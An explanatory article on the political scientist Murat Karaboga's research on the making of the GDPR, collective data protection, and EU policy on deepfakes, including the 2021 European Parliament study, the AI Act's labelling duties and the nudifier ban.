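# Murat Karaboga on deepfakes policy and AI regulation in Europe

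## Who is Murat Karaboga, and what does Karaboga's data protection research show?

Murat Karaboga is a political scientist at the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (ISI) in Karlsruhe, Germany, who studies how Europe regulates data and artificial intelligence. According to the library catalogue entry *Karaboga, Murat* in KrimDok, Karaboga has worked there since January 2014 and received a doctorate in the social sciences from Goethe University Frankfurt in 2021. *Murat Karaboga*, a speaker page from the European privacy conference CPDP, lists Karaboga as a current project manager in the institute's information and communication technologies unit. It also lists studies Karaboga has led on voice, speech and face recognition and on deepfakes, and a newer project, PRETINA, on the privacy risks of eye tracking.

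Karaboga was one of seven authors of a 2021 study on deepfakes for the European Parliament and led the team that wrote *Deepfakes und manipulierte Realitäten* (2024) for the Swiss foundation TA-SWISS. Karaboga began working on data protection earlier, partly through Forum Privatheit, a German research network in which computer scientists, lawyers, economists and social scientists studied privacy. Fraunhofer ISI was a member, and the federal research ministry funded the network for eight years. In 2021 it became Plattform Privatheit, which also advises politicians, companies and civil society (Friedewald 2023, *Daten Fairness in einer globalisierten Welt*). Karaboga has co-edited several of the network's books, including *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen* (Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues) and the papers of its tenth conference, held in October 2025. Maria Pawelec's staff page at the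 University of Tübingen lists the conference papers.

Technology assessment is research that examines a technology's likely effects on society and sets out policy options for lawmakers. A deepfake is a recording or image, made or altered with AI, that seems authentic and shows a person saying or doing something they never said or did. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, governs how companies and public bodies may use information about people. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for those who develop or use AI systems, with stricter duties for riskier systems. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries, for instance when users post illegal content.

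All of these laws went through the same procedure. The European Commission drafts a proposal. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, each work out a position on it, and both must accept the same final text. They usually agree on that text in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings between negotiators from all three institutions. Karaboga's largest work follows one law through this procedure.

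### How the GDPR came about

Political scientists had paid little attention to data protection when Karaboga began studying it. Schütz and Karaboga (2015) wrote a first political science overview of the field. It gives a short history, surveys the bodies that make and interpret the rules, and outlines the typical interests of each kind of actor. In *The emergence and analysis of European data protection regulation*, Karaboga (2018) still called the field "poorly theorized and scarcely researched".

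Karaboga wrote the dissertation *Die Entstehung der EU-Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* ("The making of the GDPR"), which Nomos published in 2024 at 735 pages, to fill that gap. It examines why the EU adopted a level of data protection that Karaboga considers unprecedented, even though industry and several member states resisted strict rules. Karaboga concludes that a coalition of data protection advocates won because many factors worked together.

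Karaboga uses "coalition" in the sense of the Advocacy Coalition Framework, a theory of policymaking which holds that the people who deal with an issue over many years (officials, politicians, lobbyists, campaigners, experts) form camps whose members share basic convictions about the issue and coordinate their work. Because these convictions change slowly, the camps are stable, and a large policy change usually requires either an outside event, such as a scandal or a change in the constitutional order, or a long process of learning. A researcher applying the theory therefore studies who believes what, who works with whom, what resources each camp has, and what happened in the surrounding world.

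Karaboga applied it to a single case in two steps. A context analysis traces data protection policy from the first national laws and the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, up to 2009. An analysis of actors and process then covers the GDPR itself. For this, Karaboga identified the organisations that took part in EU data protection policy, listed the contested points, and coded each actor's stance on them. Karaboga then used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group actors with similar positions. The analysis was run separately for each phase of the negotiations, so that camps could change in membership and new ones could appear. To follow the bargaining, Karaboga also listed the formal meetings of the Parliament's civil liberties committee, of the Council's working parties and ambassadors, and of the trilogue. This is more careful than sorting actors by reputation,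 though the result still depends on which contested points were coded.

Karaboga identifies two camps, the data protection advocates and the flexibility advocates, who wanted looser rules that left companies and governments more room. Both camps existed before 2009, and the data protection advocates had spent much of the preceding decade on the defensive. Karaboga describes a crisis of legitimacy for data protection after the turn of the millennium. Companies and governments had come to see personal data as a source of growth, and after the attacks from September 2001 to London in 2005, security policy also favoured wider use of it. In 2006 the EU adopted a data retention directive that obliged telecom companies to store records of who had communicated with whom.

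Karaboga attributes the turnaround to changes in the surroundings of the policy field. The Treaty of Lisbon made the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a right to the protection of personal data, binding in December 2009. The treaty also changed the EU's institutions in ways that mattered for the reform. The Stockholm Programme, the EU's plan for justice and home affairs from 2010, put the reform formally on the agenda. Meanwhile, data scandals had multiplied and opinion polls had shifted. Digital rights groups had begun to organise across Europe, and in Germany opposition to data retention had become a movement. Some individuals inside the Parliament and the Commission, of the kind political scientists call policy entrepreneurs, also made the reform their own project.

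The negotiations themselves fall into three phases:

| Phase | What happened | State of the camps |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, 2009–2010 | Consultations lead to the Commission's overall concept for a reform | Two loose communities of like-minded actors |
| Drafting, 2010–2012 | Lobbyists work on the Commission, the package is delayed, and the draft regulation appears | Both communities become coalitions; a third group is ready to compromise |
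| Conflict, 2012–2015 | Parliament and Council both reach deadlock, then break it; the trilogue ends in December 2015 | Two coalitions, and a group that supports data protection on conditions |

The Commission's draft gave neither coalition everything it wanted. Karaboga sorts its contents into points on which everyone agreed, points on which the Commission departed from both coalitions, and demands that it met for one side or the other. The file then stalled. According to Karaboga, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American and British mass surveillance, which began in June 2013, and the Parliament's inquiry into the scandal played a central part in ending the deadlock in the Parliament. The Parliament adopted its position in March 2014, but the Council did not adopt its own until June 2015.

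That gap of more than a year counts against the simple claim that Snowden's disclosures saved the GDPR. They reached every government in Europe at the same time, yet the ministers went on disagreeing. The outside shock seems to have helped most where an organised coalition with allies in the institution could use it, as one would expect from the theory. It is harder to say how much each factor contributed, because there is only one case and the many causes all favoured the same outcome, so nobody can remove one and see whether the result changes. The account is therefore more reliable on how the reform became possible than on which causes mattered most.

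### Did the advocates win, or did the lobbyists?

In his 2019 dissertation at the University of Helsinki, Jockum Hildén examines the same negotiations and finds that lobbying strongly shaped the text. This appears to conflict with an account in which data protection advocates overcame industry resistance.

Karaboga and Hildén disagree less than they seem to, because they judge the GDPR by different standards. Karaboga compares it with earlier law, above all the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and finds the level of protection higher than ever. Hildén looks at how lobbyists influenced the wording and what that influence means for the law's legitimacy. A regulation can be stricter than its predecessor and still be much weaker than it would have been without the lobbying. Privacy groups also lobby, so evidence that lobbyists influenced the text does not by itself show that businesses did.

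Karaboga (2022), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Gestaltungsmöglichkeiten jenseits der Ermächtigung des Individuums* (roughly, "Designing data protection law beyond the empowerment of the individual"), writes that pressure from industry kept quality criteria for certificates out of the GDPR. A certificate under Article 42 therefore shows only that a company follows rules it already had to follow. The German consumer federation vzbv (2019) published an expert opinion which found that some consumer-friendly rules were also not adopted, such as those on scoring (rating people by computed probabilities, for instance of repaying a loan). The opinion proposed 28 changes of wording.

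The two dissertations mostly measure different things, so both findings can be correct. They would conflict only over the claim that the advocates got most of what they asked for, and Karaboga's thesis does not depend on that claim. Still, "prevailed" is a strong word for a law with gaps like these. Jančiūtė (2018), in *EU politics and the making of the General Data Protection Regulation*, describes the same process as balancing the interests of the actors involved, which may be more accurate for many individual articles of the regulation.

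### Why stronger rights for individuals are not enough

The 2022 chapter turns from how the GDPR came about to whether its basic approach works. Much of the regulation relies on individuals to protect their own data. They are expected to read what a company intends to do with it, then consent or refuse. They can also ask what data the company holds, have errors corrected or data deleted, object to how the data is used, complain to an authority and go to court. The idea is that someone who checks their credit bureau file in time can have a mistake removed before it lowers their credit score.

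The first of Karaboga's two objections is that people cannot keep up with the privacy decisions they are asked to make. Karaboga cites a 2008 calculation that an average American would need 201 hours a year, or 25 working days, to read the privacy policies of every service they used. Better policies do not solve this, because a full account of complex processing is long and a short one leaves things out. People tire of deciding and click "agree", often on pages that companies have designed to steer them towards that choice. Companies only have to act on the right of access when somebody uses it, and few people do. Requests rose after the GDPR took effect and then settled at a very low level.

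More time and better information might ease that problem, but they would not help with the other one, which concerns large-scale data analysis. Such analysis often sorts people into types. Karaboga gives the example of people who drive blue cars, go to church at two o'clock every day and then visit a care home. A company can form such a group from anonymised data, to which the GDPR does not apply, and treat its members accordingly without knowing their names. The members do not know that the group exists, so they cannot consent to it or correct it. Purpose limitation, the rule that a company must state in advance what it wants data for, also fails when the analysis is meant to discover uses for the data. A very strict duty to collect less data would stop harmful analysis, but Karaboga points out that it would stop useful analysis too.

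To address this, Karaboga wants to keep individual rights and add to them, by moving more responsibility to the companies and authorities that process data and by letting organisations represent the people affected. This follows the model of consumer protection. Buyers of unsafe products do not know each other either, but an association can defend their shared interest in safe products. Karaboga thinks replacing individual rights with collective ones would go too far, since people should keep a say over their own data. Karaboga also considers it difficult to give rights to groups as such, even when the group is easy to identify, and close to hopeless when an algorithm has assembled the group and its membership changes with every run.

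### The multi-stakeholder impact assessment

Karaboga can build on Article 35 of the GDPR, which already requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The company carries out the assessment itself and has to seek the views of the people affected only "where appropriate". Karaboga thinks those words invite a box-ticking exercise used mainly to justify a decision already taken. Early research suggested that companies regarded the assessment as a necessary evil. This fits earlier experience with self-regulation, which showed that organisations do not take instruments seriously when they are meant to make them restrain themselves.

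Karaboga's remedy is to bring outsiders into the assessment, an idea that draws on work by the legal scholars Alessandro Mantelero and Lee Bygrave. The chapter describes the procedure for an unnamed company. Suppose, for illustration, that the company is a credit bureau planning to rate loan applicants by the behaviour of people who resemble them, using shopping patterns and postcodes.

The bureau would have to report the plan to the data protection authority before analysing the risks. The authority would open the procedure and agree with the bureau on who else must take part, depending on which areas of life the plan affects. Here that would surely include a consumer organisation and an anti-discrimination body, since a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin. If employers were going to buy the scores, employee representatives should also take part. Other plans might call for environmental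 groups.

These participants could collect powers of attorney from borrowers and use them to see personal data or request information on the borrowers' behalf. Where the consequences for society are very large or especially unclear, they could also inspect trade secrets, in this case the scoring algorithm, under a strict duty of confidentiality. Companies usually refuse to disclose their algorithms on the grounds that they are trade secrets. Karaboga responds that only a few named people would see them, which would make a leak easier to prevent and trace, and that the public interest should override secrecy for the gravest risks.

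The procedure should end in concrete requirements. For the bureau, these might be a ban on using postcodes, a deadline for deleting shopping data, and security standards. If the bureau met them, it would receive a certificate it could advertise, this time one that reflects quality. As a larger reward, Karaboga suggests that some certified processing could be lawful without the consent of the people affected. They could still opt out at any time, perhaps of only some parts, as long as the data can be linked to them. If the extent of society's interest is disputed, the individual decides. If the assessments showed that a whole sector was dangerous, lawmakers should write specific rules for it. Karaboga's example is the EU regulation on eCall, the in-car system that calls the emergency services after a crash. The regulation specifies in detail how manufacturers must protect the data.

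The waiver of consent is the boldest part of the plan and the easiest to criticise. It would give companies a reason to accept a slow procedure, but people could object only after their data had been used, and judging by Karaboga's own evidence on access requests, few would. The waiver is defensible only if consent, as people now give it, protects them less than a negotiated minimum would. That is plausible for the credit bureau, since borrowers can hardly refuse anyway, but less plausible for services people can do without.

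Karaboga concedes several obstacles. A group's collective interest is hard to identify when its members do not know that they form a group. Such procedures tend to include too few representatives of civil society and too many of powerful companies. The authorities would need money and political independence, by which Karaboga means answering only to parliament and taking no instructions from a ministry. Handing a question to representatives does not settle it when society is divided over it. Data protection law is also insufficient without support from competition and anti-discrimination law.

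The proposal leaves two practical questions open. Karaboga asks for secure funding for the authorities but does not say who would pay the consumer and anti-discrimination organisations, which would need staff who can analyse a scoring model. It is also unclear who decides if the bureau and the other participants cannot agree. "Far-reaching" rights to take part could mean a veto or just a hearing, and a company that expects only a hearing has little reason to make concessions.

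## What did the 2021 European Parliament study on deepfakes find and propose?

Three months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament received a study on how that proposal, the planned Digital Services Act and the GDPR could address deepfakes. The Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, had commissioned it, as Boucher (2021) explains in *New STOA study on deepfakes and European policy*. Karaboga, of Fraunhofer ISI, was one of seven authors. Three of the others worked at the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, two at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and one at a technology centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences.

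Van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, began with a literature review. They searched for articles from 2019 to 2021, added 35 reports from bodies such as Europol and NATO, and browsed forums where people exchange deepfakes and the software for making them. They also interviewed nine experts, six about the technology and its effects and three about the law. Eight of the interviews took place before the Commission published its proposal, so those experts could not comment on its wording. None of the nine worked for a social media company, although many of the policy options would apply to such companies. Three outside experts reviewed the draft options in May 2021.

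The authors present the options "without favouring one over the other", though they call a few of them advisable and conclude firmly that labels will not be enough for the worst uses. No chapter carries an individual author's name, so none of the options can be treated as Karaboga's personal demand, not even those on the GDPR, which are closest to Karaboga's earlier work.

### Three kinds of harm

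The study sorts the risks into psychological, financial and societal harm. Psychological harm affects people including the person shown, who may face bullying, defamation or extortion. Much of this was already happening in 2021. The research company Sensity estimated that 90 to 95% of deepfakes were pornography made without consent, and that about 90% of those targeted women. In 2020 it also reported that users of a Telegram chatbot that "undressed" women in photographs had already targeted more than 100,000 women.

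Financial harm includes identity theft, payment fraud and false company announcements that move a share price. In one well-known case, an attacker used a cloned voice to make a British energy firm send money to a Hungarian bank account.

Societal harm covers damage to elections, courts, science and public trust. It is the widest and least certain category, and the study acknowledges that some of these harms had not yet occurred. The experiments it cites also had mixed results. One found that political deepfakes deceived people no more often than false texts or audio recordings, while another, with 278 participants, suggested that deepfakes might be more powerful. In a third, people who knew that a video might be fake began to distrust genuine videos too, and could not tell the two apart.

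In 2018, President Ali Bongo of Gabon appeared in a video after months out of public view, and a rumour spread that it was a deepfake. According to the study, this suspicion was enough to set off a failed military coup.

A single deepfake can cause harm at several levels. For example, someone might forge a recording in which a politician discusses taking bribes, leading the police to arrest the politician shortly before an election. The politician may go to prison. Courts then have to check recordings more strictly, which takes time and money, or stop accepting them. If such forgeries become common, people may lose confidence in the justice system. Guilty defendants can also dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, a benefit legal scholars call the liar's dividend.

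### The journalist and the fake video

Another of the study's scenarios concerns an investigative journalist who has written about a corruption scandal. A friend tells her that a pornographic video of her is circulating online. Someone has put her face on another woman's body to discredit her work. The scenario resembles what happened to the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub in 2018. Many people and companies have a part in such a video, and their rights and duties differ:

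| Who | Rights and responsibilities in 2021 |
|---|---|
| The journalist | Rights over her image and her personal data, including a right to have the data deleted |
| The maker of the video | Freedom of expression, for instance for satire, though it hardly applies here; liable for the harm |
| The performers in the original film | Rights over their own images and personal data |
| The producer of the original film | Copyright in the footage |
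| The provider of the software | Made a convincing fake possible; legal responsibility unclear |
| The platform | Must remove illegal content once it knows about it, but need not search for it |
| Users who share the video | Make the harm worse; legal responsibility unclear |

The journalist has strong legal protection, but it is hard for her to use. The EU had no specific offence of deepfake pornography, but most European countries had civil or criminal provisions that a court could apply. According to van Huijstee and colleagues, only the maker was liable, and makers often hide so well that neither the police nor the platform can identify them. She can ask the platform to remove the video, but she has to report it and argue her case herself. She may not be able to afford a lawsuit. She also has to do all this while coping with the psychological damage.

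In a 2022 chapter, Karaboga criticises the GDPR for the same reliance on individuals. The journalist knows what has happened to her, unlike the unwitting group members in that chapter, but she still gets little help.

### How the 2021 AI proposal treated deepfakes

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) divided uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission wanted to ban uses with unacceptable risk and impose strict duties on high-risk ones. It considered deepfakes a limited risk, so they would only have to meet a transparency rule.

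Article 52(3) of the proposal required anyone who used an AI system to make a deepfake (the "user", called the "deployer" in the final law) to disclose that the content was artificial. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, had no duty to make labelling possible. The proposal's definition of a deepfake was broader than the study's because it also covered objects, places and events. The exceptions were also broad. Users did not have to label a deepfake if the law authorised its use for fighting crime, or if the use was necessary for freedom of expression, the arts or the sciences.

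The authors doubted that the labelling requirement would achieve much. The proposal did not explain what a label should look like. The authors read Article 71, on penalties, as leaving open whether and how authorities could punish a user who failed to label a deepfake. They also thought people who spread malicious deepfakes anonymously were unlikely to label them.

They also found it unclear whether the proposal's outright prohibitions could apply to deepfakes. They concluded that some, such as those that incite violence, would meet the conditions for a ban in Article 5. But Article 52 expressly treated deepfakes as permitted if labelled. The European Parliamentary Research Service's four-page summary for members of parliament, *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021), weakened this point. In discussing the same option, it says such deepfakes appear to meet the criteria for high risk,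 which would bring duties instead of a ban.

By contrast, the proposal did classify software that police use to detect deepfakes as high-risk, and so regulated it more strictly than software for making them. The reason is that an innocent person may go to prison if a detector accepts a forged recording or rejects a genuine one, and a defendant cannot challenge the result without knowing how the software reached it.

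### Options at five points in a deepfake's life

The study groups its policy options by the stages a deepfake passes through: technology, creation, circulation, target and audience.

#### Technology

Lawmakers could require providers to build labelling features into their software, so that the duty no longer rests on users alone. They could also classify deepfake technology as high-risk, which would require providers to assess risks, keep documentation, arrange human oversight and use high-quality data. The authors think there is a good case for this and mention no drawback. However, beauty filters and film dubbing use related technology, so a high-risk label on all of it would burden harmless uses. The authors also conclude that the risk depends on the context.

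They do warn about a third option, which would limit who can obtain the newest detection tools. This would make it harder for forgers to study and evade them, but other people without access would also be less able to recognise a fake.

#### Creation

A standard label would tell viewers what to look for. The authors also suggest narrowing the exceptions, and ask whether satire or art would lose value if people knew it was a deepfake. Often it would not. For example, the British broadcaster Channel 4 clearly labelled its 2020 parody of the Queen's Christmas speech as a deepfake.

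None of this would help the journalist, because her attacker would leave the label off, and even a labelled video would humiliate her. For such cases the authors list bans on particular uses, such as non-consensual pornography, and a separate ban on deepfakes in political advertising. They caution that banning particular uses always deters some lawful expression. Another option would require people to identify themselves before uploading certain kinds of content. This would make offenders easier to find, but anonymity also protects activists and whistleblowers.

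#### Circulation

The Digital Services Act was still being negotiated, so the authors saw a chance to add duties for platforms. One option would require platforms to run detection software and label any deepfakes it finds. A stricter version would filter videos at upload, for instance by blurring faces until the people in them consent. The authors fear that these filters could block too much and restrict freedom of expression.

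Platforms could also have to remove an unlabelled deepfake after a report from the victim or a "trusted flagger", an organisation with a recognised role in reporting content. A human would make the decision, and the uploader could appeal. Reports from the people shown, such as the journalist, could take priority. Because some reports may be false, the authors want safeguards against abuse. They also object to letting platforms decide alone what is illegal or harmful, and propose independent oversight.

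Platforms could also slow the spread of videos, for example by limiting the size of chat groups or adding a pause before sharing. This would not require anyone to prove that a video is fake, but it would also delay genuine news.

#### Target

Each member state could set up an advisory body, or give the task to an existing one, to offer victims legal and psychological support. Its staff could notify platforms, help to identify the maker and assist with a lawsuit. This may be the most useful option for the journalist, because the staff would take on work that the law had left to her. The study mentions no drawbacks and does not estimate the cost.

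Other options concern the GDPR, which already applies to a deepfake of a living person. The maker usually needs consent from both the person whose face appears and the person in the original footage. Without consent, the maker needs a legitimate interest that outweighs their rights, which someone mocking a famous politician might have. Because that balance is hard to judge, the study suggests that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, issue guidelines on deepfakes. These could also clarify when the maker of a deepfake service must carry out a data protection impact assessment. The national authorities might also need more staff and money. A later revision of the GDPR could add voice and facial data to the categories that receive special protection.

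#### Audience

Unlike deepfake labels, authentication systems mark genuine recordings. Viewers can check where a video came from using a digital watermark or a record of its origin. But such a record could expose a journalist or whistleblower, and audiences could dismiss footage from citizens who lack the right equipment.

The study also recommends media literacy. It proposes teaching habits, such as hanging up on a suspicious caller and ringing back through another channel, rather than expecting people to learn to spot fakes by eye. This advice has aged well because it works however good the fake is.

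### Why rules for AI are not enough on their own

Van Huijstee and colleagues consider rules for the technology necessary but give three reasons why these will not suffice.

Techniques other than AI can produce much the same result. The study's main example was 3D animation, which has become a weaker example now that AI can generate realistic video from a written description. Cruder methods are better examples. Someone made the American politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk by slowing down a real video. In 2021, European politicians believed they were speaking with an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but the caller was probably a look-alike. A law that applies only to AI would cover neither case.

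The harm also depends on how a deepfake spreads. This is convincing for political disinformation, which needs an audience, and for the journalist's video. It is less so for telephone fraud, where the attacker needs to deceive only one person and needs no platform. Platforms also compress, crop and re-encode videos, which can destroy the traces that a detector needs, according to *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of research. The 2021 study had already warned about compression.

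Their last reason is that deepfakes are hard to define in law. Whether a video seems authentic depends on who is watching and what they know, and nobody can reliably predict whether someone will use a given technology for deepfakes. Angelica Fernandez of the University of Luxembourg, one of the nine interviewees, raised the same difficulty and was surprised that the Commission had included deepfakes in its proposal. Still, vagueness alone is a weak argument against a rule. Courts regularly decide whether an advertisement would mislead an average consumer, and they could judge deepfakes similarly. The problem is more serious for rules on providers, because the same video generator can make a commercial or a fake speech by a minister. This supports regulating particular uses, as the authors suggest, and counts against their option of treating all deepfake technology as high-risk.

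### The forecast for 2026

The authors also predicted how deepfakes would develop over five years, a period that ended in July 2026. They expected the tools to become abundant, easy to use, and built into everyday software and social media. They expected the risk of malicious use to grow from low to moderate or high. Platforms and public awareness would prevent some of the harm, but advanced attackers would still be able to make fakes that nobody could detect.

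The 2021 study was right about access to deepfake technology. The computer scientist Siwei Lyu wrote in Fortune (2025) that almost anyone could now make a deepfake video, and that ordinary people could no longer tell synthetic media from real recordings. A reprint in Down To Earth, *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, specifies that this applies especially to low-resolution video calls and social media clips. Even so, the study's prediction that only advanced attackers would produce such convincing fakes was too cautious.

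Abuse has grown as well, though it is hard to say by how much. Lyu cites an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to 8 million in 2025. That works out to growth of 300% a year, not the nearly 900% that the article also gives. The number of files also doesn't show how many people they harmed. *Explaining deepfake* (Rijo, 2026) describes fraudulent advertisements with fake celebrities as part of a wave of scams that costs victims billions. The forecast's starting point was questionable, because the risk in 2021 was low only for spectacular political incidents. By the study's own account, a single chatbot had already been used to target more than 100,000 women.

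Public trust is harder to assess. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reports that the digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. But "fake" can include much more than deepfakes, and the estimate does not measure what viewers believe.

The authors did not foresee how the technology would change. In 2021 most deepfake programs used either an autoencoder, which learns the features of a face and rebuilds it with a different expression, or a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one program makes images and another tries to recognise the fakes, so the first improves whenever the second catches a fake. Newer diffusion models learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. They can produce high-quality forgeries even without much source material, according to *Deepfakes* (2026)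 by TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office.

Many systems now generate whole scenes from text. *Believe it or not*, an article in Shaastra, the magazine of the Indian university IIT Madras, describes synthetic content that no longer needs an authentic source. It names OpenAI's Sora 2 among the models that made such content more realistic in 2025. Companies cannot control all of these systems because some are open-source. *SynthForensics*, a collection of test videos for detectors, contains 6,815 clips from five open-source models.

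This change affects the study's arguments that better detectors would lead to better fakes and that detection tools should be kept secret. The first argument relied partly on the fact that a GAN learns from a detector. Diffusion models do not normally train against one, so the case for secrecy is now weaker, although forgers can still test their work against any detector they obtain.

The journalist would also be in a different position if her attacker generated the entire video today. With no original film, there would be no producer with a copyright claim and no performers whose images the attacker had reused, so she would have to act without them. TAB reported in March 2026 that enforcing the law in Germany was still often difficult, particularly against sexualised deepfakes.

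## How well does EU law deal with deepfakes, and which proposals were adopted?

Karaboga (2023) describes the EU's rules on deepfakes as a patchwork in *Die Regulierung von Deepfakes auf EU-Ebene*, a chapter in a German book on digital hate speech. Karaboga wrote the chapter alone, drawing on the 2021 Parliament study, while the DSA and the AI Act were still drafts.

Most research treats deepfakes as disinformation and focuses on elections and public trust. Karaboga observes that most of the actual damage came from pornography directed at women, which is closer to hate speech. The two problems need different laws, because a label can stop a fake speech from misleading voters but does little for the target of a pornographic deepfake.

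### What the older laws cover

Some of the older laws deal with what a deepfake shows. The GDPR applies to the deepfake itself and, as Karaboga notes, to the development of deepfake software, because developers train it on databases of real people. Copyright law requires the maker to get permission before reusing a film scene, with exceptions for parody and caricature. This helps the film studio more than the person whose face appears. EU rules on child sexual abuse material and terrorist content are stricter but cover little else.

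Other rules deal with how deepfakes spread. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive, revised in 2018, requires video platforms to protect minors and the public with measures such as age checks, labels and filters. Karaboga thinks the directive could help contain deepfake pornography. The Commission first relied on a voluntary code for platforms to counter disinformation, then gradually tightened it, for example by asking for standard indicators of whether the code worked.

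The EU had no law specifically on deepfakes, unlike several American states. California and Texas had banned manipulated videos of candidates in the period before an election, and Virginia had made it a crime to spread fakes in order to defame, intimidate or extort someone. Karaboga judges that EU rules, combined with national laws on defamation and intimidation, have a similar effect. This judgment is generous, because a defamation law is of little use to a victim who cannot find the person responsible. Karaboga raises the same problem about the GDPR.

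China required app providers to label deepfakes, platforms to find unlabelled ones, and users to register with an ID or phone number. Karaboga rejects this degree of surveillance as incompatible with fundamental rights. However, the chapter's own suggestions include milder forms of labelling by providers and detection by platforms.

### Gaps in the draft DSA and the draft AI Act

Before the DSA, the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 obliged platforms to delete illegal content once they knew about it. It did not define what counted as knowing, so a platform could argue that a user's complaint was not enough and wait for a court order. People whose posts a platform had wrongly deleted could object in only some member states. Karaboga writes that the Commission knew of these weaknesses by 2012. The Commission still relied on voluntary action until countries such as Germany and France passed their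 own laws and the rules began to diverge.

The draft DSA kept the old principle but added a common procedure for reporting illegal content and a way to appeal against removals. Karaboga expected this to make it easier to get unlawful deepfakes deleted. However, the draft did not define illegal content, so a deepfake still had to break some other law to count as illegal.

In the chapter, Karaboga also warns about upload filters. The draft did not require platforms to check every upload against the law, but it let them filter for breaches of their own rules. A cooking forum's operator, for example, could automatically block posts that broke the forum's rules. Karaboga feared that large platforms would copy legal prohibitions into their own rules, filter for those, and delete lawful posts to save effort, and that few users would sit through a long appeal.

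Karaboga suggests that if platforms were going to filter anyway, lawmakers could take up the 2021 study's option of filters that label fakes or blur faces. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about filters, but labelling is easier to defend than blurring because a wrong label does less damage than a deletion.

The main criticism of the AI Act is that it does not require providers to build labelling into their software. A company could legally sell a program that deliberately left out any label, though this hardly mattered for popular face-swap apps, which already stamped a logo on their videos. Karaboga argues that a duty for providers would close this gap, but concedes that some would then offer their software from outside the EU. It was also unclear how the authorities would recognise an unlabelled deepfake.

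Karaboga ends by doubting that the two laws would be useful, since much of the research on the effects of deepfakes rests on assumptions. The US Congress had ordered annual reports on deepfakes for five years, and the EU had nothing comparable. Karaboga returned to the need for evidence in a keynote in Karlsruhe in October 2025, calling for better information on who is affected by deepfakes, how badly, and whether existing laws protect them, according to Fraunhofer ISI's *Generative AI and deepfakes* (2025).

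### Marking and disclosure under the AI Act

The final AI Act does require providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. This duty, set out in Article 50(2), has applied since 2 August 2026. According to a summary by RTR (2026), Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, the marking must be robust, effective, interoperable and reliable as far as technically feasible. It need not be visible to viewers.

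The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers with systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026. Violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

Article 50(4) requires the deployer to tell people that they are looking at a deepfake. The 2021 draft exempted art and satire altogether, but the final law only relaxes the duty for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work, perhaps in the credits. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime remain exempt.

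The law firm Cobalt reports that the Commission has published guidelines and that a voluntary code of practice on marking now exists. According to the European Parliament and Council, a company that follows the code does not automatically comply with the law. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it may adopt binding common rules instead.

### Labels on platforms

Article 35 of the DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks their services create for society. One measure, listed in point (k) of its first paragraph, is to label realistic fakes prominently and give users an easy way to flag them.

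The law firm Taylor Wessing overstates Article 35 of the Digital Services Act by calling it a requirement to mark deepfakes proactively. The article lists measures that platforms "may" take, so a platform could argue that a different measure reduces the risk just as well. The deepfake provision is, however, broader than the AI Act in that it does not mention AI, so it could cover the slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi, which the AI Act does not cover.

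### The ban on nudifier apps

The EU's strictest rule on deepfakes bans "nudifiers", apps that undress people in photographs. The Parliament and the Council agreed on it in May 2026 and added it to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices through the omnibus. It has applied only since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has explicitly consented to the material being made. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The rule on intimate material does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or edits that only change the background of an existing intimate picture.

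A provider may not sell or release a system intended for this purpose. The ban can also apply to an ordinary image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. As safeguards, the European Parliament and Council mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Providers must also respond, as far as is reasonable for the system, when people get around these safeguards. This is easier for a company that runs its model on its own website than for one that has released it for anyone to download. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

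Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. *Transparenzpflichten bei der Nutzung KI-generierter bildlicher Darstellungen in Werbekampagnen* (2024), a paper by the German parliament's research service, explains that the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely private purposes. A teenager who uses an app at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image therefore probably does not violate the AI Act, though the app's provider may.

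The same exception could free the journalist's attacker in the 2021 study from the duty to disclose, if the attacker acted out of a private grudge. Courts might read the exception narrowly when someone posts a video publicly. In a 2003 data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing details about other people on an open website was not a private activity.

### Criminal law and the GDPR

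For private offenders, criminal law matters more. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish anyone who makes a sexually explicit deepfake of a person without consent and makes it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also punish threats to do so. The directive does not require them to punish someone who makes such a deepfake but keeps it private. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to write these rules into national law.

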